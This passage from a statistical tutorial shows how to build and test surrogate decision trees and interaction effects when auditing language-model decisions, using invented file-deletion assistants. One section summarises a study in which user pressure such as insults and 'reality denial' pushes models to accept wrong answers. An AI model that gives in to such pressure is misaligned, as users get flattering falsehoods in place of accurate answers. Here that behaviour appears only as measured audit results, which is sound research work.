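3. For each rival split, estimate the chance that it would win on a new batch of the same size.
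4. Add up these chances. The total is an upper limit on the probability that a new batch would lead to a different split.
5. If the total is below a chosen level α, make the split. Otherwise, generate more inputs and return to step 2.
6. If the number of inputs reaches a fixed maximum, make the split that is ahead at that point.

The procedure also estimates how many inputs it will need. Let *z* be the gap between the best split and its rival, divided by the standard error for predicting that gap in a new batch. If *n* inputs aren't enough, the next target is

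*n*′ = *n* × (*z*_α / *z*)²

where *z*_α is the value of *z* that α requires. The backup example has a gap of 2 points. The standard error is about 6 points, larger than the 4 points mentioned earlier because chance affects both the old batch and the new one. That makes *z* one third. With α = 0.1, *z*_α is 1.28, so the 800 queries would have to grow to about 11,800. (The method uses Gini scores, but when both splits divide the cases evenly, effect sizes give nearly the same answer.) If the gap were 1 point instead of 2, the number would be four times as large.

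Zhou and colleagues tested the method on a simulated problem with five factors. They trained one random forest, then built 100 trees to explain it at each of three limits on the number of inputs per split (10,000, 100,000 and a million). The trees became more alike as the limit rose, and with a million inputs all 100 had the same structure. Fidelity, the share of cases on which the trees agreed with the forest, was about 95% and changed little as the limit rose. Measuring fidelity alone would therefore not have shown that trees built from smaller samples gave different explanations.

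One example from medicine is a questionnaire for severe depression, with 88 questions and 836 patients. The tree needed at most five questions per patient and agreed with the forest in about 90% of cases. With up to 500,000 inputs per split, 86 of 100 attempts produced the same tree. Some splits still reached the limit without a clearly best choice, probably because so many questions carry similar information.

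Querying a random forest half a million times costs almost nothing, but prompting a large language model that often could be very expensive. A language model's yes/no decisions are also noisier than the probabilities that Zhou and colleagues took from their forests, so each query gives less information. It makes sense to spend the query budget on the splits near the top of the tree and those that matter for safety, and to label the others as uncertain.

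More queries won't break an exact tie between two factors. Suppose an assistant deletes files whenever the user is authorised and the files have a backup, and never otherwise. With an even mix of cases, each factor changes the deletion rate by exactly 50 percentage points, so which one the tree splits on first depends on chance. The tie is harmless here because both possible trees have three leaves and make the same predictions.

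The query distribution can also cause a tie. In the original deletion example, authorisation and logging have equal gains when about 74% of the requests come from unauthorised users. Near that mix, the root will keep changing even though the assistant's behaviour is clear. Changing the mix breaks the tie, but the new root reflects the analyst's choice of mix as much as the assistant's behaviour.

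If the tied trees make different predictions, new queries can help only if the analyst aims them at cases where the trees disagree. If the predictions are the same, the analyst can show both trees or choose one by a rule fixed in advance, such as the fewest leaves. Zhou and colleagues note that a partly accidental structure is acceptable when the tree will replace the model, because the tree is then the real reason for each decision. A tree meant to explain the original model has to be reproducible. Their method makes the tree reproducible only for one fixed model, so a new version of the assistant would need new queries and a new tree.

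## Reading interactions from the tree and testing them

A faithful and stable surrogate tree shows which factors help predict the target model's decisions, but two factors can both help without interacting. If they don't interact, you can write the output as a sum of two parts, one that leaves out the first factor and one that leaves out the second (Friedman and Popescu, 2008, *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*).

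### What main effects miss

Neither linear nor logistic regression reproduces the deletion assistant's compliance rates with only one term per factor. Every linear prediction is off by exactly 15 points, a quarter of the 60-point interaction. Each logistic prediction is off by about 7 points, in the same direction as the linear one.

These errors are easy to overlook because the linear regression explains 79% of the variation between the four rates. Both regressions also predict a rate above 50% for every combination except logged requests from unauthorised users, so they make the same yes/no predictions as the three-leaf tree and match the same 85% of the assistant's decisions. You have to compare the predicted rates with the real ones to see the interaction.

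Adding an interaction term, also called a product term, fixes the logistic regression as well as the linear one. Its logistic coefficient is 3.04, the natural logarithm of 21, because logging divides the odds of compliance by 21 for unauthorised users (from 7:3 to 1:9) and leaves them unchanged for authorised users. Regression can therefore describe this pattern as well as a tree can, once someone has specified which two variables interact.

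### Why factors on the same path may not interact

Two factors can interact in a tree's predictions only if they share a path, because otherwise no leaf depends on both. Sharing a path doesn't guarantee an interaction, although people commonly read trees as if it did. Friedman and Popescu warn that rules involving several factors can cancel out when combined, leaving no interaction.

Take a second invented assistant, with these compliance rates:

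| User | Logging off | Logging on | Effect of logging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised | 80% | 60% | −20 points |
| Unauthorised | 40% | 20% | −20 points |

Logging has the same effect on both groups, so there is no interaction. A tree still needs four leaves to reproduce the table, with both factors on every path, because each leaf gives only one rate. The logging split appears on both branches with the same 20-point drop, which shows that the effects are additive.

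Pruning can remove one of those two splits. Suppose that 90% of requests come from authorised users and that logging is on for half of each group. By the gain formula, authorisation gains 0.0288 at the root and logging gains 0.02, so authorisation comes first. Logging then gains 0.02 within each branch. Weighted by the branch's share of the cases, this is 0.018 for authorised users and only 0.002 for unauthorised ones. Pruning with α = 0.005 leaves this tree:

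```
Is the user authorised?
|-- yes: Is logging on?
|        |-- yes: complies in 60% of cases
|        |-- no:  complies in 80% of cases
|-- no:  complies in 30% of cases
```

Logging also matters for unauthorised users, but a reader of the tree would naturally conclude that it matters only for authorised ones. The default setting in rpart would produce the same regression tree, because the missing split explains only 0.4% of the total variation. A minimum leaf size can also cause this error, but a depth limit doesn't, because it would cut both branches at the same level.

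Before treating a missing split as a missing effect, an analyst should compare the rates with logging on and off within that leaf. With 1,000 requests in total, the unauthorised leaf would hold 100, and the 20-point difference would have a standard error of about 9 points. That is too imprecise to measure the effect well, but it is enough to show that the missing split is not good evidence that the effect is zero.

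Correlated factors can also appear on the same path without interacting. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) points out that a rule with several factors may reflect only the separate effects of correlated ones. For example, suppose the assistant becomes steadily less willing to delete files as their number grows, and the total size of the files rises with their number but has no effect of its own. The tree might split first on the number of files and then on their size, although a second split on the number would have described the assistant better.

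Friedman and Popescu's remedy is to multiply a candidate split's gain by a constant κ, greater than 1, if its factor already appears higher on the path. This favours a second split on the same factor over a split on a correlated one. They recommend the largest κ that doesn't make predictions worse on held-out data, since too large a value would also keep out real interactions. The remedy helps with numeric factors but not yes/no factors, which can't split the same path twice.

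### How the scale changes the answer

Suppose that switching logging off raises an assistant's compliance from 5% to 15% for outside users and from 45% to 55% for staff. Both changes are 10 percentage points, so there is no interaction on the probability scale. But the odds of compliance are multiplied by 3.4 for outside users and by 1.5 for staff. In log-odds, the changes are 1.21 and 0.40, so a logistic regression would need a product term to fit these rates, while a linear regression would not.

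An interaction can also appear in probability but not in log-odds. If switching logging off multiplied the odds by 3.4 for everyone, the staff rate would rise by 28 points, from 45% to 73%, while the rate for outside users would rise by 10 points.

Rates near 0% or 100% often cause this kind of disagreement because they can move only a few points closer to the limit. If urgency raises compliance from 40% to 60% for one group and from 95% to 98% for another, the effects are 20 and 3 percentage points. In log-odds they are 0.81 and 0.95, so the second group has the slightly larger effect.

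Some interactions are present on both scales. In the original deletion example, logging has no effect on authorised users and a large effect on unauthorised ones. No change of scale that keeps the rates in the same order can make a zero effect equal to a non-zero one. The same is true when a factor raises the rate in one group and lowers it in another. These interactions are the safest to report. (The second assistant's rates of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% happen to have no interaction on either scale, because they are symmetrical around 50%.)

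For other interactions, the analyst should choose a scale before seeing the results. Probability is the natural choice when the number of incidents matters, since an increase of 10 percentage points means 100 more deletions per 1,000 requests whatever the starting rate. CART also scores its splits on this scale. Log-odds suit rare behaviour better, as the researchers at AISI argued. If the two scales lead to different conclusions, a report should give the four rates so that readers can see why.

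### Testing a suspected interaction on new data

The data that produced a tree are a poor test of it. With 12 factors there are 66 pairs, and even if none of them interact, the largest apparent interaction will typically be about 2.6 standard errors from zero. On its own, such a result would look convincing. A surrogate tree's analyst can avoid this problem by querying the target model again:

1. Write down the pair of factors, the expected direction of the interaction and the scale.
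2. Send new prompts with all four combinations of the two factors in equal numbers, and set the other factors at random.
3. Calculate the difference of differences, with an interval.
4. Fit a regression with a product term to the new data.
5. Correct for the number of pairs tested.

For step 3, let *p* with two letters be the compliance rate for one combination, with A or U for authorised or unauthorised and L or N for logged or not. The difference of differences is

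*D* = (*p*_AL − *p*_AN) − (*p*_UL − *p*_UN)

With *n* independent decisions in each combination, the standard error of *D* is the square root of the sum of the four values of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. In the deletion example, *D* is (90 − 90) − (10 − 70) = 60 points. With 200 decisions per combination, the standard error is 4.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 50 to 70 points.

Measuring an interaction as precisely as a main effect takes four times as many queries. *D* is the difference between two effects of logging, while the main effect of logging is their average, so *D* has twice the standard error. If the interaction is half as large as the main effect, detecting it equally reliably takes 16 times as many queries. An interval that includes zero may just mean that there were too few queries, so a report should give the interval and not only state that the test failed.

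If the regression includes only the two factors, the linear product coefficient equals *D* exactly, so step 4 adds nothing. Step 4 helps when other factors vary by chance between the four groups, because the regression can adjust for them. The logistic product term gives the same comparison in odds. For the 800 new decisions, the estimated ratio of 21 would have a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 49.

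It often helps to send each prompt in all four versions, changing only the two factors. This removes other differences in wording and subject between the groups. The four results for a prompt are not independent, so the simple formula above doesn't apply. You can calculate *D* for each prompt, average these values, and estimate the standard error from how much they vary between prompts.

Testing all 66 pairs at the usual 5% level would produce 3.3 false alarms on average if there were no interactions. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.08%, so a result must be at least 3.4 standard errors from zero to pass. If the analyst uses the tree to pick three pairs and tests only those on new data, the threshold is 1.7%, and a result must be at least about 2.4 standard errors from zero. Using the tree to choose the tests therefore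 makes them more sensitive, but only if the data are new.

### Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic

The *H-statistic* puts a number on the strength of an interaction without assuming a particular form for it. It starts from *partial dependence*, which is the model's average output when you fix one or more factors and let the others vary as they do in the data. Let *F*ⱼ and *F*ₖ be the partial dependence on two separate factors and *F*ⱼₖ their joint partial dependence, each with its overall average subtracted. Then

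*H*² = Σ(*F*ⱼₖ − *F*ⱼ − *F*ₖ)² / Σ*F*ⱼₖ²

where the sums run over the cases in the data. If the factors don't interact, *F*ⱼₖ equals *F*ⱼ + *F*ₖ and the result is zero. For the deletion example, in percentage points:

| Request | Joint (*F*ⱼₖ) | Sum of separate parts (*F*ⱼ + *F*ₖ) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised, unlogged | +25 | +40 | −15 |
| Authorised, logged | +25 | +10 | +15 |
| Unauthorised, unlogged | +5 | −10 | +15 |
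| Unauthorised, logged | −55 | −40 | −15 |

The average squared difference is 0.0225 and the average squared joint value is 0.1075, so *H*² is 0.21. This is the 21% of the variation that the linear regression missed.

Partial dependence can be calculated for any model because it requires only the model's outputs at chosen inputs. The calculation should use the target model's outputs rather than the surrogate's. For the second assistant, which has no interaction, *H*² is zero on the real rates but about 0.04 on the predictions of the misleading pruned tree.

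With real data, *H* is almost never exactly zero, so Friedman and Popescu compare it with its values on artificial data that contain no interaction. They fit an additive model to the original data, generate new outcomes from it, repeat the whole fitting procedure, and recalculate *H*. They tested this on 5,000 simulated cases with 100 factors, of which only eight mattered. The statistic for each factor's interactions with all the others correctly identified the five factors that interacted. Versions of *H* for pairs and triples then showed that the first three formed a three-way interaction.

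Refitting a small model repeatedly is easy, but nobody can retrain a commercial language model to find out what *H* would be without interactions. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) criticises the lack of a significance test that works for any model. It also notes that there are no agreed thresholds for a strong or weak interaction, that *H* can exceed 1, and that estimates from a random subset of the data can be unstable.

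*H* can also rank pairs badly. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) applied it to a boosted model, a sum of many small trees, on simulated data whose only true interaction was between the first two factors. *H* missed that pair and was highest for two pairs of factors that had no effect.

The denominator probably explains this. Suppose two useless factors in the deletion experiment happen to give rates of 66%, 64%, 64% and 66%. Neither has a main effect, so all of their tiny joint variation counts as interaction and *H*² is 1, nearly five times the value for authorisation and logging. Friedman and Popescu recommend considering only factors that matter overall, and suggest dividing by the model's total variation to find influential interactions. For yes/no factors in a randomised experiment, *D* is easier to interpret and comes with an interval, so *H* is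 mainly useful for numeric factors and for ranking many candidates.

### Trees with a regression in each leaf

An ordinary tree uses splits for main effects and interactions alike, which is why its paths are hard to interpret. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Surrogate Locally-Interpretable Models with Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms*, use splits only for interactions, or nearly so. Their method, SLIM, puts a regression in each leaf instead of a single number:

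1. Fit a regression with main effects only to the target model's outputs.
2. For every candidate split, fit a separate regression of the same kind on each side.
3. Choose the split that most reduces the total squared error.
4. Repeat within each group, then prune splits that improve the fit too little.

The regression at the root fits the second assistant's rates perfectly, so SLIM makes no split and does not produce the false interaction. For the original assistant, the root regression has 15-point errors. Splitting on authorisation removes them all, because each group then gets its own effect of logging. Splitting on logging also removes them all, so chance determines which factor appears in the tree. Either way, the tree has one split, and comparing the regressions on its two sides shows the other factor in the interaction.

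Hu and colleagues automate that comparison. They measure how much each factor's fitted effect changes when a node splits, as a share of the total change. In a simulation with 100,000 cases and no interactions, pruning left only the root, and its regression matched the target model's outputs with an R² of 0.998. When they added several interactions, the tree first split on a factor that interacted with three others, and two of those three accounted for 99% of the change. The third interaction appeared at a later split.

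They also tried it on a model of hourly bicycle rentals. The first split separated working days from weekends and holidays, and the hour of the day accounted for more than 98% of the change. Working days have rental peaks around the morning and evening commutes, while other days are busiest from 10 am to 4 pm. Working days made very little difference to the average number of rentals, so they would have seemed unimportant in a list of main effects. The final tree had only three leaves and an R² of 0.986 on test data.

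A split in SLIM still isn't proof of an interaction. If the leaf regression uses straight lines and a factor's effect is curved, the tree may split to follow the curve. Hu and colleagues therefore use flexible curves for numeric factors. The scale also matters, because a pattern that needs no split with linear regressions in the leaves may need one if the leaves predict log-odds. Pruning can also remove a split from one branch and keep it on another, as in ordinary trees.

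*Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) compares SLIM with three methods that choose the factor by a statistical test before looking for a threshold. One of them, GUIDE, records whether the regression's prediction for each case is too high or too low, then tests whether this depends on a single factor or on a pair of factors. With the deletion assistant's compliance rates, the prediction is too low for half of the authorised groups and half of the unauthorised ones, so the direction of the error is unrelated to authorisation alone, and the same is true of logging. The two factors together determine the direction completely, so the pair test would find the interaction.

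These trees need good numerical outputs, such as probabilities or rates from repeated prompts. They also take more computation than CART. With 100 factors and 50 thresholds each, SLIM must compare 5,000 splits at a node and fit two regressions for each split. The shortcuts that Hu and colleagues describe make this manageable, and it takes much less computation than querying a large language model. SLIM had high fidelity in Mairhöfer and colleagues' comparison, but they caution that it may need a large tree when strong interactions remain within small groups.

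### Identity labels in prompts

Audits of language models can mistake separate effects that add up for an interaction. Many audits report a combined bias when a model treats people with two attributes worse than people with only one of them. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) shows that separate effects can easily meet this criterion. In the second deletion assistant, lacking authorisation lowers compliance by 40 points and logging lowers it by 20. Together they lower it by 60, which is worse than either alone but is just the sum of the two effects, so there is no interaction.

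The researchers wrote 10,000 descriptions of fictional Indian people, with six attributes such as caste, religion and gender identity. They set most of the attributes independently and asked language models to rate each person on 82 questionnaire items. From the models' answers, they built 150 artificial data sets that kept each attribute's effect but removed all interactions. The common rule, with its usual significance test, wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 of the 738 pairs of attribute values in each data set. A comparison with the sum of the separate effects wrongly flagged an average of 0.09.

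Much of this difference comes from the significance test. Audits often shuffle the identity labels among the people described. This removes main effects as well as interactions, so almost any real effect looks unusual. Rahul and colleagues instead keep the additive prediction for each person and randomly flip the sign of what is left over, so only the interactions disappear. With this better test, the common rule made few false alarms but found only 32% of the interactions the researchers had planted, while their own method found 84%.

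The benchmark favours their method because most of the planted interactions affected many questionnaire items at once. When an interaction affected only one item, separate regressions with product terms found 97% of cases and their method found 53%, although the regressions also raised many more false alarms. A yes/no decision, such as whether to delete files, is a single outcome, so a regression with a product term is probably better for it.

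Rounding the answers to whole numbers caused false alarms for every method. Suppose a model's underlying ratings are 2.2 for a person with neither attribute, 2.4 with either one alone and 2.6 with both. These ratings are additive, but after rounding they become 2, 2, 2 and 3, which looks like an interaction. On rounded data, the new method raised a false alarm in 20% of data sets, above its 5% target, and the published alternatives did so in at least 73%.

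In the real answers of 13 open models, the new method detected interactions in an average of 3.0% of the pairs, and the common rule detected them in 7.1%. Only about nine pairs per model were detected by both. On the questionnaires' overall scores, gender identity and sexual orientation had the strongest interaction in every model. A follow-up test that changed only those two labels in otherwise identical descriptions confirmed the interaction in all 13. The same kind of test found an interaction between caste and class in 12 models. The main search had missed it because it had too few cases with those combinations.

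Most of these effects were small, and many were fragile. Typical models gave a queer transgender person 0.28 fewer points on a 21-point anxiety scale than we would predict from each label separately. Rewording the prompts weakened or removed this difference in most models. Only about half of all flagged pairs reappeared with a new set of descriptions.

### Components of an AI agent

*More Is Not Always Better* tested an agent built on a small Llama model with every combination of five components: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. This gave 32 scores on questions that require looking up several facts. A regression with five main effects explained 91.6% of the variation in the scores. Adding all ten pairwise interactions raised this to 93.7%, but R² on scores left out of the fitting fell from 0.872 to 0.748. The paper concludes that the components' effects are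 mostly additive.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds because tool use alone explains about 86% of the variation in the published scores. The tool-use instructions also told the agent how to submit an answer, so agents without them were at a disadvantage. The success of the main-effects regression is therefore weak evidence about whether the other four components interact. The larger regression also fitted 16 coefficients to only 32 scores, so it was likely to overfit even if some of the interactions were real.

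The same scores do show signs of interaction. Adding structured reasoning to an agent with only tools lowered its score from 0.284 to 0.217, but adding it to an agent with tools, planning and reflection raised the score from 0.160 to 0.254. Structured reasoning and reflection each lowered the tools-only agent's score when added alone, but adding both lowered it only slightly, to 0.271. If their separate effects had added up, the score would have been 0.145, so the interaction raised the score by 0.126.

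This interaction shrank with more data. In the paper's reruns of some of the agents with ten random seeds, the average scores were 0.233 with tools alone, 0.215 with reasoning added, 0.193 with reflection added and 0.220 with both added. The difference of differences was 0.045, about a third of the original estimate. The first estimate was probably too high partly because this interaction was chosen as the largest in one set of noisy scores.

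### Pressure from the user and the system prompt

*Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (An, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests whether user pressure makes a model accept a wrong answer. The system prompt told the model to put accuracy first or to keep the user satisfied. The user's message suggested a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and could include any combination of four kinds of pressure: demands for obedience, insults, conditional approval, and "reality denial", an instruction to accept the user's version of the facts. The researchers ran all 32 combinations of system prompt and pressure on six models and fitted logistic regressions with product terms between the system prompt and each kind of pressure.

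For the three open Qwen3 models, no product term for accepting the wrong answer was statistically significant. In the 32-billion-parameter version, the coefficients imply that reality denial multiplied the odds of giving in by 3.3 under the accuracy prompt and by 3.8 under the prompt to satisfy the user. These effects are nearly equal in log-odds but not in probability. If the rate of giving in under the accuracy prompt started at 10%, reality denial would raise it by about 17 points, while the rise under the prompt to satisfy the user would be about 32 points.

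For Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, reality denial had almost no effect on average, and its main effect wasn't statistically significant. But the coefficients imply that it multiplied the odds of giving in by 3.6 under the accuracy prompt and cut them by more than half under the prompt to satisfy the user. An analysis with main effects alone would have made Gemini look unaffected by reality denial.

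This interaction doesn't depend on choosing log-odds, because the effect changes direction. A tree could find it by splitting first on the system prompt and then on reality denial in both branches, with opposite results. The published regressions have no product terms for pairs of pressures, such as an insult combined with reality denial. The experiment includes every combination, so the same data could be used to test those six pairs.

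## Interactions that step-by-step splitting misses

CART can suggest a pair of factors for testing only after it has split on one of them, and it chooses each split by how much a single factor improves the fit. In the original deletion example, authorisation improves the fit enough to become the root split, and the effect of logging then appears among unauthorised users. If neither factor in a pair improves the fit on its own, the splitting rule does not favour starting with either of them.

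### Two factors that look useless alone

Take a third invented assistant, at a company with a sales team and an engineering team. Each request comes from one team and concerns files that belong to one team. The assistant usually deletes files for the team that owns them and refuses the other team:

| User's team | Files' owner | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | Sales | 90% |
| Sales | Engineering | 10% |
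| Engineering | Sales | 10% |
| Engineering | Engineering | 90% |

This pattern is an *exclusive or* (XOR), because the assistant usually refuses if the user or the files, but not both, belong to sales. When the four combinations are equally common, each team's requests succeed 50% of the time, and so do requests about each team's files. Splitting on either factor first therefore gains 0.5 × 0² = 0. After a split on the user's team, a split on the files' owner gains 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32 in each branch, more than the largest gain at any node in the original example (0.18).

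With only these two factors, CART would probably find the pattern by chance, because rates in real data are almost never exactly equal and one factor would show a tiny gain. If the data also included ten yes/no factors that don't affect the decision, such as urgency, all 12 would have a true gain of zero at the root. The first split would then depend on noise, and it would use one of the two relevant factors about one time in six.

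After an irrelevant root split, noise again determines which of the 11 remaining factors each branch splits on. Only about 45% of requests would reach a split on the user's team or the files' owner within their first three splits. If noise continued to determine the splits until every path included one of those two factors, the tree would need about 250 leaves on average to describe a pattern that four leaves can represent.

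A minimum-gain rule makes this worse. In 800 decisions, the best of 12 useless factors typically gains about 0.002, so a rule that requires a gain of 0.01 would almost always stop at the root and leave a single leaf with a rate of 50%. A reader would conclude that the assistant's decisions are close to random, even though a correct tree could predict 90% of them.

Growing the tree first and pruning it later helps, because cost-complexity pruning scores a whole branch at once. In the ideal four-leaf tree, the first split doesn't lower the impurity, but the whole branch lowers it from 0.5 to 0.18, or 0.107 for each of the three extra leaves, so pruning keeps the branch. But pruning can't replace a bad first split with a good one. If urgency is at the root, it has to stay, because the useful splits are below it. With 800 decisions, 250 leaves would hold about three decisions each, so many paths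 would run out of cases before they reached either relevant factor. With 10,000 decisions, most paths would get there, but few readers would recognise one simple rule scattered over hundreds of leaves.

The analyst could avoid this problem by recoding the table to include a single factor for whether the user's team owns the files. That factor has a main effect of 80 points, so CART would find it at once. But an analyst who thought of adding it would already suspect the interaction.

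### The marginal signal bottleneck

A tree that chooses each split by looking at one factor at a time can miss an interaction between the user's team and the files' owner, because neither factor looks useful until the tree has split on the other. Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024) proved in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* that with many factors, collecting more data barely helps with this problem, which they call the *marginal signal bottleneck*.

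For XOR, the proof goes roughly like this:

1. Delete the column for the user's team. The remaining factors now carry no information about the decisions, so a greedy tree chooses among them at random.
2. Restore that column and delete the one for the files' owner. Again the tree chooses at random.
3. A tree grown on the full table makes the same choices as these two trees until it picks one of the two relevant factors. The chance that it ever does so on a given path is therefore at most the sum of the chances in the two random trees.
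4. Each split roughly halves the cases, so a path through *n* cases has only about log₂ *n* splits. With *d* factors, the chance that a path includes either relevant factor is at most 2(log₂ *n* + 2)/(*d* − 1).

With 100 factors and 10,000 decisions, this limit is 31%. Doubling the number of decisions adds only one more split to a typical path and raises the limit by two percentage points, so the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of factors.

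The general result needs some notation. Code each factor as +1 or −1. Any function of the factors is then a sum of products,

*f*(*x*) = Σ α_S × (product of the factors in *S*)

where each *S* is a set of factors and α_S is its coefficient. A set with one factor is a main effect, and a larger set is an interaction. List the sets with non-zero coefficients as *S*₁, *S*₂, …, *S*ᵣ. The function has the *merged staircase property* if some ordering of this list satisfies

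|*S*ᵢ \ (*S*₁ ∪ … ∪ *S*ᵢ₋₁)| ≤ 1 for every *i*

In words, each new term may bring in at most one factor that no earlier term contained.

The original deletion assistant has the property. Its compliance rate is 0.65 + 0.25*a* − 0.15*l* + 0.15*al*, where *a* is +1 for authorised users, *l* is +1 when logging is on, and both are −1 otherwise. The *a* and *l* terms each introduce one new factor, and the interaction term introduces none. The team assistant lacks the property because its rate is 0.5 + 0.4*uo*, where *u* is the user's team and *o* is the files' owner, and the *uo* term introduces both factors at once.

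A greedy tree can find a factor that has no main effect. In *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂, the second factor has none, but its effect shows up once the tree has split on the first. Tan and colleagues give the example *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, where the tree can still find the third factor even though it appears only in a three-way interaction. This doesn't work for *x*₁ + *x*₂*x*₃, because the first factor isn't part of the interaction and splitting on it doesn't help the tree find the other two.

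If only *s* of the *d* factors matter, the number of cases needed grows as follows:

| Function | Greedy tree | Best possible tree of the same type |
|---|---|---|
| Has the property | 2^*s* × log *d* | 2^*s* × log *d* |
| Lacks the property | Exponentially in *d* | 2^*s* × log *d* |

The right-hand column shows that the data contain enough information and that a tree can express the pattern, so the failure comes from the greedy search. For XOR with *d* factors and *n* decisions, if *n* is no more than 2^(δ(*d*−1)/2 − 2), the tree's expected squared error is at least 1 − δ times the error of always predicting the average. With 100 factors and δ = 0.5, this bound applies up to about 7 million decisions. With 12 factors and the same δ, the limit is below two decisions, so the one-in-six calculation is a better guide for a small experiment.

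The results assume that the yes/no factors are independent and evenly split, which Tan and colleagues admit is unlikely to describe any real data set. But a prompt experiment with evenly randomised factors produces this kind of data. The lower limits also apply to random forests and to any other splitting score that uses one factor at a time, so switching from Gini to entropy won't help.

The property doesn't guarantee success, because terms can cancel within a branch. The function *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₂*x*₃ has the property, but where *x*₁ = −1 it reduces to −1 + *x*₂*x*₃, which is XOR again. Exact cancellation requires perfectly matched coefficients, so it should be rare, and near-cancellation is more likely. If the term that would start the search has a small coefficient α, a greedy tree needs at least about 1/α² cases.

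A small main effect can be enough to start the search. Tan and colleagues simulated noise-free XOR data with up to 50 factors and 32,768 cases, and the number of cases CART needed grew exponentially with the number of factors. When they added a main effect of only 0.02*x*₁, the exponential growth disappeared. A small main effect is harder to detect in noisy yes/no decisions. If the team assistant helped sales users 2 percentage points more often than other users, it would take about 30,000 decisions for that difference to reach 3.5 standard errors.

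In a safety test, behaviour that needs several conditions at once is a more likely worry, and greedy trees handle it better. Suppose an assistant deletes files if and only if five yes/no conditions all hold. Each condition alone explains 1/31 of the variation at the root. After a split on one of them, each of the others explains 1/15 in the branch where it holds, then 1/7 after the next, so the signal gets stronger with each such split. However, the tree needs more data, on the order of 4^*s* cases instead of 2^*s* for *s* conditions, ignoring smaller factors.

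### Searching more than one split at a time

Four kinds of method try to get past the bottleneck. The costs below are for 12 yes/no factors.

| Method | How it can find the XOR pair | Cost | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise tests | Tests every pair at a node where no single factor is significant | 66 extra tests per node | Three factors that show nothing in pairs |
| One-step lookahead | Grows a tree under every possible root before choosing one | Up to about 18 times CART's at depth 4 | Mostly the same three-way patterns |
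| Optimal tree | Searches all trees up to a size limit | A search over a huge number of trees, most of which it can rule out unseen | Patterns that need a deeper tree |
| Bayesian tree | Makes random changes to a whole tree and sometimes accepts a worse one | Many repeated updates | Any pattern, if the search gets stuck |

**Pairwise tests** are the cheapest. Loh's GUIDE algorithm uses them for regression trees and then prunes as CART does, according to *Regression tree models for designed experiments*. Loh (2009), in *Improving the precision of classification trees*, gives a version for classes:

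1. Test each factor for an association with the decision. With 12 factors, the p-value must be below 0.05/12.
2. If any factor passes, split on the one with the strongest association and skip the pairs.
3. Otherwise, test every pair by comparing the decisions across its combinations of values. The p-value must now be below 0.05/132.
4. If a pair passes, choose the first split by how mixed the four groups are after both splits.
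5. If no pair passes, use the factor with the strongest association from step 1.

Step 2 addresses a problem with an earlier algorithm, CRUISE, which ran both kinds of test every time. There are usually more pairs than single factors, so the smallest p-value often came from a pair, and CRUISE could pass over a factor with a strong main effect. But with step 2, an unrelated main effect can delay the pair tests until the nodes are smaller. This wouldn't matter much for the team assistant, because 100 decisions would normally be enough for its pair to pass the test.

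Loh tested the method on 1,000 simulated cases in two classes, arranged like the squares of a 4 × 4 chessboard, with eight irrelevant factors added. The ideal tree has 16 leaves. C4.5 and a conditional inference tree made no splits and got 480 cases wrong. The rpart tree had 13 leaves and got 347 wrong. CRUISE got only 3 wrong but needed 29 leaves, because it chose each split without regard to later ones. Loh's method got 4 wrong with 19 leaves and never split on an irrelevant factor. QUEST, which tests only single factors, got 27 wrong with 46 leaves, so a method without pair tests can sometimes find the pattern by chance if its tree grows large enough. All these errors are on the cases used to grow the trees, so they don't measure how well the trees would predict new cases.

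**Lookahead** scores a first split by the errors of the tree that can be grown below it. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) describes a method that tries each possible root, uses CART to grow the rest of the tree, and keeps the root with the fewest errors. The method then repeats this at the lower nodes, replacing a branch only if the new one fits better. For the team assistant, a depth-2 tree that starts with the user's team has a 10% error rate, while one that starts with urgency has an error rate of about 50%, so lookahead chooses team as the root.

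On ten small data sets with trees of depth 3, CART fell short of the best possible tree by 4.5% on average, and this lookahead method by 0.9%. CART's largest shortfall, 12%, was on Monks-problems-1, an artificial data set in which the answer depends partly on whether two attributes match. The lookahead method's shortfall there was 1%. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) proves that on some constructed data, lookahead trees are almost perfect while a greedy tree is barely better than a coin toss.

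A wider search also has more chances to fit noise. Over 51 small data sets, the 2026 method did better than CART on new cases at depth 3 (82.4% against 81.1%) but worse at depth 8 (84.1% against 85.2%), even though it fitted the training cases better. The trees in this comparison were not tuned on validation data.

**Optimal trees** don't depend on the first split looking good. In the same comparison, an exact method for numeric factors finished 42 of the 51 small data sets at depth 3 but couldn't complete the set at depth 4. Another exact method, DL8.5, took an average of 167 seconds at depth 8. It accepts only yes/no factors, but many prompt experiments use only those. Most optimal-tree programs minimise classification errors instead of fitting rates, and Tan and colleagues knew of only one program for optimal regression trees.

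**Bayesian trees** treat the tree as uncertain. The program proposes a random change, such as adding or removing a split, and accepts or rejects it based on how well the new tree fits the data and how plausible it was beforehand. Because the program sometimes accepts a worse tree, it can pass through a useless first split on the way to a good second one. But Tan and colleagues cite a proof that the search becomes greedier as the data grow, which causes trouble with XOR. This is a serious drawback for surrogate trees, which otherwise benefit from large samples.

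Changing the mix of cases can also help, because the effects in XOR cancel only when the mix is even. If 70% of the requests concerned sales files, sales users would succeed 66% of the time and engineers 34%. Splitting on the user's team at the root would then give a gain of 0.05, enough for CART to find it. The analyst can get the same effect by giving some of the existing cases more weight and refitting the tree. The method works less well as more factors are involved. For a three-way version of the same pattern, a 70/30 mix in the other two factors gives the first one a main effect of only 13 percentage points.

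### Many trees instead of one

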